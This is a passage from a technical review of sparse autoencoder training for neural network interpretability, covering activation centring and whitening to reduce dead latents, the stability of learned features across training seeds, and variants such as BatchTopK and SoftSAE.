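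The centred autoencoders also found more known biology. Simon and colleagues took 187 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, and counted those that at least one latent detected with an F1 score above 0.7. With k = 16, the counts on ESM3 were:

| Latents | Concepts, uncentred | Concepts, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured more concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192. Most of the uncentred autoencoder's latents were probably dead, which would help explain the result. In another uncentred ESM3 autoencoder of the same width, trained with k = 64, only about 1,400 latents were alive. The wider autoencoder may therefore have had fewer live latents than the narrower one, though it took more compute to train. On artificial data, where the true directions are known, the average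 cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

Gao and colleagues already centred the activations by starting b_pre at the geometric median of a sample, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations in it. The uncentred TopK autoencoders of Simon and colleagues therefore lack part of the original recipe, so the 72% on AlphaFold3 doesn't measure how the full recipe would perform. They add an explanation of when centring matters. On GPT-2 it has almost no effect, which may be why researchers could leave it out without noticing a difference. Anthropic's 2025 recipe starts the decoder bias at zero, but its initial encoder biases also cancel the constant part, one latent at a time.

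Centring on the geometric median is safer than centring on the mean when a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. The median and mean were nearly the same in 15 of the 19 networks. But in layer 16 of the language model ModernBERT, centring on the mean raised the share of outranked latents at initialisation from 55% to 89%, while centring on the geometric median lowered it to zero.

Mean-centring also helps ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, although on AlphaFold3 a centred JumpReLU autoencoder avoided dead latents only by activating more than 640 latents per input, against a target of 64. Even with mean-centring, high learning rates and strong L1 penalties can kill latents during training. Simon and colleagues warn that lowering k over time can do the same, although Makhzani and Frey introduced that schedule to keep latents alive.

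### Evo1 and whitening

Centring still left many latents dead in Evo1, a model of genomes. In the middle layer, it reduced the share of dead latents at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. All of these latents were outranked, as expected once centring removes the offset.

Some latents are dead before training starts because Evo1's activations vary in very few directions. Four of the 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them) account for 99% of the variance. If the activations varied along only one direction, each pre-activation would be the input's position along that direction times a fixed weight. Top-k would select the latents with the largest positive weights for inputs on one side of zero, and those with the most negative weights for inputs on the other. At k = 64, at most 128 latents could ever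 be active, however wide the dictionary.

Whitening removes this imbalance. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations so that each coordinate is a principal component, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$x' = D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \bar{x})$$

The columns of E are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix D contains their variances. After whitening, the activations vary equally in every direction. This left no dead latents at initialisation in Evo1 or in the worst layer of any other network tested. For Evo1, partial whitening was enough, and replacing each variance λ with about λ^0.4 reduced the share of dead latents to zero. Dividing each original dimension by its standard deviation without rotating first only reduced the share from 73% to 49%, because the dimensions stayed correlated.

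To find layers that need whitening, Simon and colleagues use the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the variance is spread over. If p_i is the share of the variance along component i, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank equals the dimension d if all directions vary equally and 1 if only one direction varies. They recommend whitening when it is below about 2% of d. Their data support using this threshold as a warning sign rather than a rule. Of the eight listed layers below 2%, five still had 21% to 73% dead latents after centring, but the other three had at most 2.3%. All the listed layers above 2% had at most 1% dead latents.

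If the loss is computed on whitened activations, errors in directions that barely vary, and may be mostly noise, count as much as errors in the directions that vary most. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, avoid this problem by undoing the whitening before they compute the loss. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. Whitening raised the accuracy of single-latent probes from 0.754 to 0.809 but lowered explained variance from 83.7% to 79.4%. Two measures of how cleanly latents separate concepts didn't change significantly.

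Whitening must have helped produce these better latents by changing the encoder's inputs or the course of training. Simon and colleagues attribute them to the changed weighting of directions in the loss, but the loss was computed in the original space, so whitening couldn't have changed that weighting. Sarawatula and Klindt did not test centring alone, so some of the gain could come from removing the mean.

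### Low-rank attention outputs

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) had already offered low rank as an explanation for dead latents in language models. The outputs of attention layers had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimension, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Among the public *Llama Scope* autoencoders, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents.

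Wang and colleagues also trained their own TopK autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. With 32,768 latents, the shares of dead latents after training were:

| Activations | Effective rank | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
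| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs always had more dead latents than the residual stream of the same layer, and a larger k reduced the number almost everywhere. But effective rank can't fully explain the dead latents. At k = 32, the residual streams of layers 15 and 23 differ in effective rank by less than 1%, yet one had 46% dead latents and the other 0.3%. These autoencoders also started with both biases at zero, so an offset in the mean may have contributed. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

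Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes the starting weights, not the data. It finds the directions in which the centred activations vary most, usually the top 768 of 4,096, and projects the random dictionary directions onto the space they span. The encoder starts as the transpose of this dictionary, so no latent begins in a direction in which the activations vary little. Using anywhere from 256 to 2,048 directions worked well, but projecting onto a random subspace made the results worse.

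On the attention output of layer 15, with 32,768 latents and k = 50, an average of 16,144 latents were dead with ordinary initialisation, 55 with AuxK and 4 with the new initialisation. The normalised errors were 0.334, 0.322 and 0.317 respectively. In layer 7, the new initialisation left 5,308 latents dead, compared with 98 for AuxK, but still reconstructed better, so some of the latents that AuxK revives evidently contribute little to reconstruction.

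With a million latents, ordinary training left 87% of them dead. Reducing this to below 1% required both the new initialisation and SparseAdam, a version of the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients for each weight, and this average goes out of date while a latent is inactive. When the latent becomes active again, the outdated average can cause an oversized update that makes it inactive again. SparseAdam updates the averages and weights only where the gradient is nonzero.

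Active Subspace Initialization helped little on the residual stream of layer 15, whose activations already vary in most directions. It also failed when k started large and was lowered during training. In similar experiments with JumpReLU, Wang and colleagues saw the latents drift out of the chosen subspace while many latents were active at once.

It doesn't solve the problem in Evo1 either. One or two of the top 768 directions of Evo1's activations still dominate, so top-k keeps selecting the same few latents. Simon and colleagues got low shares of dead latents only by projecting onto one or two directions, which confines the whole dictionary to a line or a plane. They describe Evo1's effective rank of about 3 as far below the ranks of 1,000 to 2,400 in the attention outputs. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, because Wang and colleagues compute the shares p_i from standard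 deviations instead of variances, which gives higher values. For two directions with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the effective rank is 1.36 with standard deviations and 1.06 with variances. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, but the 2% guideline doesn't apply to ranks computed from standard deviations.

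## Whether two training runs learn the same features

Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. If two runs on the same activations differ only in their seeds but learn different dictionaries, some of their latents depend as much on the starting weights as on the language model. How often this happens varies with the activation rule and k.

### Matching latents by cosine similarity

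The latents of an autoencoder have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore pair latents across runs by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions.

Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in the first run with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the first run has two latents for the word "yellow" and the second has one. Many-to-one matching pairs both with that one latent, while one-to-one matching has to pair one of them with an unrelated latent.

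The computation needed for one-to-one matching grows with the cube of the number of latents. Matching 131,000 latents took EleutherAI, a research group, eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. The choice of matching method seems to matter little for TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the resulting sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

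Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This is a loose standard because it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, at which only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. But 0.7 is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

EleutherAI chose the 0.7 threshold by running the one-to-one matching twice, once on encoder rows and once on dictionary directions. The threshold excluded over 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagreed. Ratings of the latents' explanations also give it some support. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how similar the explanations of matched latents were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34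 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

### How much two TopK runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied a strict version of this test. They counted a latent as shared only if the encoder and dictionary matchings both paired it with the same latent in the other run, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two runs of a TopK dictionary with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Two runs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%, although an earlier EleutherAI post reported 53% for the same kind of autoencoder.

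They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in an average run had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would have had no partner. The latents therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, which a single percentage does not show.

Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable, so a single run can evidently miss features that another run finds. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given an explanation of it predicted with 87% accuracy where the latent was active. The latent's nearest counterpart in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to short character sequences inside longer words.

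Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap on Pythia-160M fell as k or the number of latents increased, and rose with longer training. They plot these trends without giving percentages, but later experiments provide figures for both k and training length.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, with k = 64 and 16,384 latents. For each latent in a chosen run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

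On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. Most latents were near one of the two extremes. At this layer, 45% to 52% of latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by setting groups of latents to zero. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. In separate tests, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for this difference. Removing the unstable latents still changed explained variance only slightly, and it damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did. This may be partly because stable latents more often have very large activations.

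A language model's explanations of what unstable latents respond to mostly described the surface form of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Its explanations of stable latents were more often about phrases and grammatical roles. The term "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents.

### L1, TopK and other activation rules

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for five designs on the same layer, each with 16,384 latents:

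| Autoencoder | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
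| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With an L1 penalty, almost no latents are unstable, but reconstruction is clearly worse. Even with 91 active latents, the L1 autoencoder explains less variance than TopK with 32. BatchTopK behaves almost exactly like TopK, so letting the number of active latents vary between inputs doesn't improve stability. JumpReLU is perhaps the best compromise. At an L0 of 93, it explains as much variance as TopK at k = 80, with a third as many unstable latents.

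Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs with an L1 penalty than with TopK on GPT-2, even at equal sparsity, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same ranking. Song and colleagues found the opposite when they trained seven designs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and averaged the similarity over all one-to-one pairs. TopK had the highest average, 0.82 at k = 20, compared with 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for L1. TopK also had the highest average on Gemma-2-2B, 0.79, compared with 0.57 for L1.

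The two measures treat dead latents differently. Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary, and many of their L1 latents were dead or nearly so. These latents have almost no similarity to their partners, so they lower the average. Song and colleagues also chose the setting with the highest consistency for each design, so they didn't compare designs at equal sparsity. On Pythia-160M, the best L1 penalty was the strongest they tried, and a stronger one might have given higher consistency.

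Duplicate latents can distort the comparison the opposite way. If both runs contain several near-copies of the same direction, each copy has a close match in the other run, which raises the similarity score even though the extra copies represent nothing new. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found many duplicates in L1 dictionaries. In their own method, which replaces the encoder with a full search for the best sparse code, a version with 5,564 duplicates among 12,288 latents had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for a version with one duplicate. L1 is probably more stable than TopK when few of its latents are dead, since three groups found this, but duplicates may account for some of the difference.

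### Stability at larger k

The TopK rows in the table cover only values of k up to a tenth of GPT-2's width of 768. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, went much further. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 dimensions, using three seeds for each k. After a billion tokens, the results for one of the runs at each k were:

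| k | k as a share of the width | Latents active often enough to count | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.5% | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 25% | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 50% | 21.4% | 3.4% |

A latent counts here if it was active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, and the last column is a share of all latents. The test for "stable" is also easier to pass than in the GPT-2 experiment, because a latent needs a match in only two other runs. A latent that reappears in 80% of runs has a 64% chance of passing this test and almost no chance of passing the GPT-2 test, which has 95 comparisons. The 64% here and the 52% on GPT-2 are not comparable.

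At k = 256, 69% of the latents never fired, even though training used AuxK. Dead latents explain only part of the drop in stability, because just 16% of the latents that were active often enough were stable. Lowering the similarity threshold to suit each k didn't eliminate the drop either.

So many dead latents are unusual at a large k. The remaining latents fired on about one token in ten on average, which resembles the dense solutions that Gao and colleagues saw at large k. Lim and colleagues used the same fairly high learning rate, 0.001, for every k, so some of the collapse may come from poor training settings rather than from k itself.

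### Crowded regions of the dictionary

Training several autoencoders to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. Their best predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

They found that latents in crowded regions tended to be more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, because every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region could be divided up in many ways. At k = 64, a randomly chosen stable latent had more crowded surroundings than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. The same comparison for how often latents are active gave 61%. Combining crowding with five other statistics raised the figure from 82% to 87%.

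A latent in a crowded region has more chances to pass the 0.7 threshold by accident, so Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents were active. For stable latents, the median correlation between the two partners' activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. They also randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. After this rotation, crowding had no predictive value.

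They suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run represents with several latents. A less interesting possibility is that an isolated latent has learned little. A latent whose direction has barely moved from its random start would have no close neighbours and no match in another run, and requiring at least 100 activations would not necessarily exclude it.

### Why the runs differ

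Insufficient training explains much of the disagreement between short runs, but not what remains after long ones. In the Pythia-70m experiment at k = 64, among latents that were clearly stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. At k = 256, however, stability stayed near zero throughout training. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

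Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to an arbitrary choice of basis. Any two perpendicular directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so two runs can represent the same plane with different pairs of latents. If so, the unstable latents of different runs should lie in the same part of the activation space even though they don't match one by one.

The evidence partly supports this. The directions of the unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the layer's width, compared with about 80% for stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also captured another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. However, 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions is still 450 to 500 dimensions, and two runs can share a subspace of that size yet learn largely different features.

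Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, because four evenly spaced latents would put every direction in the plane within 45 degrees of one of them, close enough to match at the 0.7 threshold. Many of the latents must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane or clustered in a small part of it.

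A k that is too large for the layer also makes the choice of latents ambiguous. If two different codes, each with k active latents, give the same reconstruction, then some combination of at most 2k dictionary directions adds up to zero. Any set of more than d directions in d dimensions allows such a combination, so once 2k exceeds d, no dictionary can guarantee that each reconstruction has only one code. For Pythia-70m, the limit is k = 256. Real autoencoders reconstruct only approximately, so ambiguity should set in at a much smaller k, which fits the steady fall in stability on GPT-2 between k = 32 and k = 80.

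Song and colleagues use the same condition to prove that two TopK autoencoders must learn the same dictionary, apart from order and scale. Their theorem requires zero reconstruction error and data that cover an enormous number of combinations of latents, so it doesn't apply to language models in practice.

These causes can act together, and their importance varies between layers. In GPT-2 with 16,384 latents and k = 64, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4 but only 3% at layer 10. Widening the dictionary to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share at layer 4 to 9%, but the same change raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries overlap less therefore does not always hold.

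A dictionary with fewer unstable latents can also reconstruct well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. This method requires training several autoencoders first, and some of the chosen latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during the brief training.

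### Why a stable latent can still be wrong

Checking whether latents are stable across training runs rules out some errors. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatic explanations of latents from this random model could still score well, so explanation scores alone would not have revealed that the model had learned nothing. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how well two runs agreed and how well they recovered the true directions.

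But repeating a run can't reveal an error that the data or the training objective causes every time. For example, runs with different seeds can all mix correlated features in the way *Sparse but Wrong* describes, and their features can still match perfectly. At the 32-degree tilt in the earlier two-feature example, a latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true direction, so it would pass the 0.7 threshold even when compared directly with that direction. Song and colleagues likewise warn that too small a k may give features that are consistent but incomplete.

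Latents can also be correct but differ between runs. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The latents had an average similarity of 0.95 when matched to the true features, but only 0.77 when matched to the latents of another run. With twice as many latents as features, each run had several good candidates for representing the same feature, and different runs learned different ones.

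In their seed experiments, Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order, so their results cover only the effect of the initial weights. Lim and colleagues think that the shared order probably makes latents easier to match. The experiments did not test how many latents would still match if the order or dataset changed.

Matching dictionary directions does not test the encoder. In a small artificial model, Bal found latents whose directions matched a true feature with a similarity above 0.999 but which never fired on 500 inputs containing that feature. The activation correlations on Pythia-70m make this failure unlikely for most stable latents there. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a stricter test for image models, which removes a latent in one autoencoder and its match in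 another and compares how the model's output changes. Two latents could pass this test and still both represent the same mixture of features.

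## Variants that let the active count vary or add a penalty

A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 uses 32 latents for every token. At the first token of a text, there is little to represent because the language model has read nothing else. A token deep in a technical sentence may need more than 32 latents. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that this fixed count is a key drawback of TopK.

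### Selecting across a batch

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the competition from the single input to the training batch. For a batch of B inputs, BatchTopK puts all the pre-activations into one list, keeps the Bk largest and sets the rest to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, writes the rule as

$$z_i^{(b)} = \begin{cases} u_i^{(b)} & \text{if } (b,i) \in \mathcal{I} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

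where 𝓘 contains the positions of the Bk largest values, b numbers the inputs and i the latents. The count averages k per input, but a single input can have more active latents or fewer. The rest of training, including AuxK, stays as in TopK.

Take a batch of two inputs, four latents and k = 2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values:

| Input | Pre-activations | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
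|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.5, 2.2, 0.1 | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 |
| B | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.3 | 1.0 |

If the dictionary directions are perpendicular and have length one, each dropped value adds its square to the error. TopK then has a total error of 4.90, almost all of it from the value of 2.2 it drops on input A. BatchTopK's total error is 0.15 with the same number of active latents.

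*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which here set how much a latent must lower the error to be active. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the example, TopK uses a latent on input B that lowers the error by 0.09 and leaves out one on input A that would lower it by 4.84. BatchTopK would not make this selection because it applies the same threshold to both inputs.

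The rule depends on activation strength, which isn't quite the same as the input's complexity. If all of B's values were ten times as large (10, 3, 2 and 1), BatchTopK would keep two latents on each input, although B's content would be unchanged. Rescaling every input to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, reduces this problem. *SoftSAE* raises the related objection that several strong activations on one input may be redundant rather than separate features.

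### One threshold after training

Under BatchTopK, whether a latent activates depends on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose input A shares its batch with an input C whose pre-activations are 4.0, 3.5, 2.9 and 2.6. The four largest values in the batch are now 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.9, so A keeps one latent instead of three. Anyone using the autoencoder to study a text needs each token's code to stay the same regardless of what else is in the batch.

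After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch selection with a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest activation that survived:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{i}^{(b)} : z_{i}^{(b)} > 0\}\big]$$

The batch of A and B gives 1.0 and the batch of A and C gives 2.9, so θ would be their average, 1.95. With this threshold, A keeps three latents, B none and C all four. Real training batches vary much less than these because each mixes thousands of tokens. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096, so at k = 32 each batch keeps 131,072 activations. Once trained, the model is a JumpReLU autoencoder with a single threshold for all latents.

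In practice, the number of active latents drifts from k when a threshold replaces BatchTopK's batch selection, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses BatchTopK for all its autoencoders, calls the two forms equivalent. In the experiments of *SoftSAE*, BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B averaged 302 active latents after training with k = 320, and 76 after training with k = 80. On image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the number rose from 140 to 153. Those autoencoders were trained on one image collection and evaluated on another, so the threshold may have been too low for the second.

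The drift can also hurt reconstruction. *Cross-Layer TopK* applied batch selection to a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the SAE jointly predicts the outputs of all of a language model's feed-forward blocks from their inputs. Switching to thresholds lowered the number of active latents per token from 360 to 289 and raised the unexplained variance from 26.98% to 29.04%. Some of that rise may come from comparing training text with validation text.

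This transcoder had a separate threshold for each latent, averaged over only the batches in which the latent fired. Those were the batches where the latent was strongest, so the thresholds were too high, especially for rare latents. A single threshold for all latents avoids this bias because every batch has a smallest surviving activation to include in the average.

### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

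Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens and k = 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2 with 12,288 latents, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error and a smaller rise in prediction loss than TopK at all three values of k. At k = 32, it also did better at most of the dictionary sizes they tried, from 3,072 to 24,576 latents. On Gemma with 16,384 latents, it also outperformed TopK at every k.

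The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2, BatchTopK did better on both measures at every level of sparsity. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error throughout, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions at k = 32 and 64. BatchTopK keeps TopK's practical advantage over JumpReLU, because a researcher sets the average number of active features directly.

The autoencoders activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were start-of-text markers, as one would expect from the objection to a fixed count. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

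BatchTopK's gain over TopK is small in later measurements. On Gemma-2-2B, *SoftSAE* reports that both explained 88.2% of variance at k = 80 and 90.4% at k = 160, with BatchTopK using about 5% fewer active latents. On CLIP at k = 140, BatchTopK explained 94.3% against TopK's 93.3%, but used 9% more active latents. Interpolating TopK's results to compare the two at equal active counts puts BatchTopK ahead by at most a few tenths of a percentage point on either model. The improvement is real and has almost no downside, but its size suggests that the fixed count was not a major source of TopK's reconstruction error.

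BatchTopK may also favour the wrong latents. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, describe an "activation lottery", in which latents that fire rarely but very strongly are selected over weaker, more regular ones. Their alternative scores each latent on its activations across the batch, then selects only from the best-scoring latents. On Pythia-160M, restricting selection to a small set of latents improved probing and reduced absorption, but reconstruction became somewhat worse. The evidence for the lottery is weaker. They built an artificial dataset with rare, strong features to demonstrate it, but BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance there, while their own autoencoders failed to train properly.

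BatchTopK doesn't guarantee that every latent fires in a batch. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* independently introduced nearly the same batch rule, along with a second rule that makes every latent fire in every batch. The second rule leaves no dead latents, much like the lifetime sparsity of Makhzani and Frey's winner-take-all autoencoders.

### Learning a count for each input

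*SoftSAE* trains a small network to predict how many latents each input needs. The predicted count is

$$\hat{k} = k_{\max}\,\sigma(\text{MLP}(x))$$

where σ squeezes the network's output into the range from 0 to 1, and k_max is twice the target average k. The network has one hidden layer as wide as the dictionary, and its first weights are a copy of the encoder's.

Because an exact top-k selection would pass no gradient to this network, the autoencoder multiplies each activation by a weight p_i between 0 and 1 during training. Antczak, Wojciechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *LaPrune*, write the weights as

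$$p_i = F\!\left(\frac{u_i - b}{t}\right), \qquad \sum_i p_i = \hat{k}$$

Here F is a smooth step, equal to ½eᵛ for negative v and 1 − ½e⁻ᵛ for positive v. The temperature t sets how gradual the step is, and the barrier b is the value that makes the weights add up to k̂.

For input B from the earlier example, with t = 0.1 and k̂ = 1, the barrier is 0.67 and the four weights are 0.98, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. Raising k̂ to 1.5 lowers the barrier to 0.34 and raises the second latent's weight to 0.33. The reconstruction changes smoothly as k̂ increases, so the gradient can indicate whether a higher count would have reduced the error.

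Without a limit, the network would always ask for more latents. *SoftSAE* adds a penalty on the average predicted count:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\big)$$

At the β = 5 used, the penalty is about 0.001 when the average number of active latents is one below the target and about 1 when it is one above. The network can therefore activate many latents for one input only by activating few for others.

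Soft weights can also make the code look sparser than it is, because a latent with a tiny weight still passes on a little information, which the decoder can amplify. For the last part of training (10,000 of about 146,000 steps on Gemma), the count network therefore stays frozen and an exact top-k selection replaces the soft one, with k̂ rounded to a whole number.

The predicted counts are higher for pictures that look more complex. Pictures of one object on a plain background, many of them birds, get low counts, and pictures with text or several objects get high ones. Blurring part of a picture lowers the count more than covering it with a black rectangle does, apparently because the network treats the rectangle's sharp edges as content.

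These are the results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents. The absorption columns give the measured share of absorption, so lower is better:

| Target k | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, SoftSAE | Absorption, TopK | Absorption, SoftSAE | Absorption, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.8% | 82.1% | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 85.7% | 84.6% | 0.275 | 0.226 | 0.056 |
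| 80 | 88.2% | 87.4% | 0.159 | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| 160 | 90.4% | 89.1% | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 320 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.110 |

SoftSAE reconstructed slightly worse than TopK at every target number of active latents. It used 5% to 10% fewer latents than the target, but that explains only part of the gap at most settings. On CLIP, the two designs performed almost equally well. If inputs differed greatly in how many latents they needed, a well-learned count should have improved reconstruction, but SoftSAE did not reconstruct better than TopK.

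The latents themselves look somewhat better. SoftSAE had less absorption than TopK at every target count except 20, though Matryoshka autoencoders had much less still up to k = 160. SoftSAE also did well at high k on two tests of removing a concept by editing latents, but Chanin's audit found both tests unreliable at their standard settings. Since SoftSAE changes both the count and how the selection is trained, the comparison can't show which change reduces absorption.

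A researcher still has to choose the target average, so SoftSAE doesn't settle what k should be. It also adds other settings, including the maximum count, the weight and sharpness of the budget penalty, the temperature t and the length of the final phase. The settings in the paper came from an extensive automated search. Antczak and colleagues point out that the effect of a fixed temperature depends on the scale of the pre-activations, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving t. Their method replaces the temperature with a hardness setting between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on scale.

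SoftSAE also takes longer to train. On Gemma, it needed about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 for the other designs, and the soft selection becomes a bottleneck for dictionaries of around 65,000 latents.

*Cross-Layer TopK* varies the count between layers instead of between tokens. Its transcoder for Qwen3-8B activates exactly 360 latents per token, selected across all 36 layers. A middle layer received up to 14 latents on average, and the last layer fewer than one. Unexplained variance fell to 27.07%, from 27.64% with a fixed ten latents per layer. The middle layers that were hardest to reconstruct improved by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, while the last nine layers got slightly worse. Selecting across the batch, which also lets the count vary between tokens, improved the overall figure by only another 0.09 points during training, and the later switch to thresholds made it worse. Cross-Layer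 TopK needs no threshold after training because each token's total count is fixed.

### Adding a penalty before the selection

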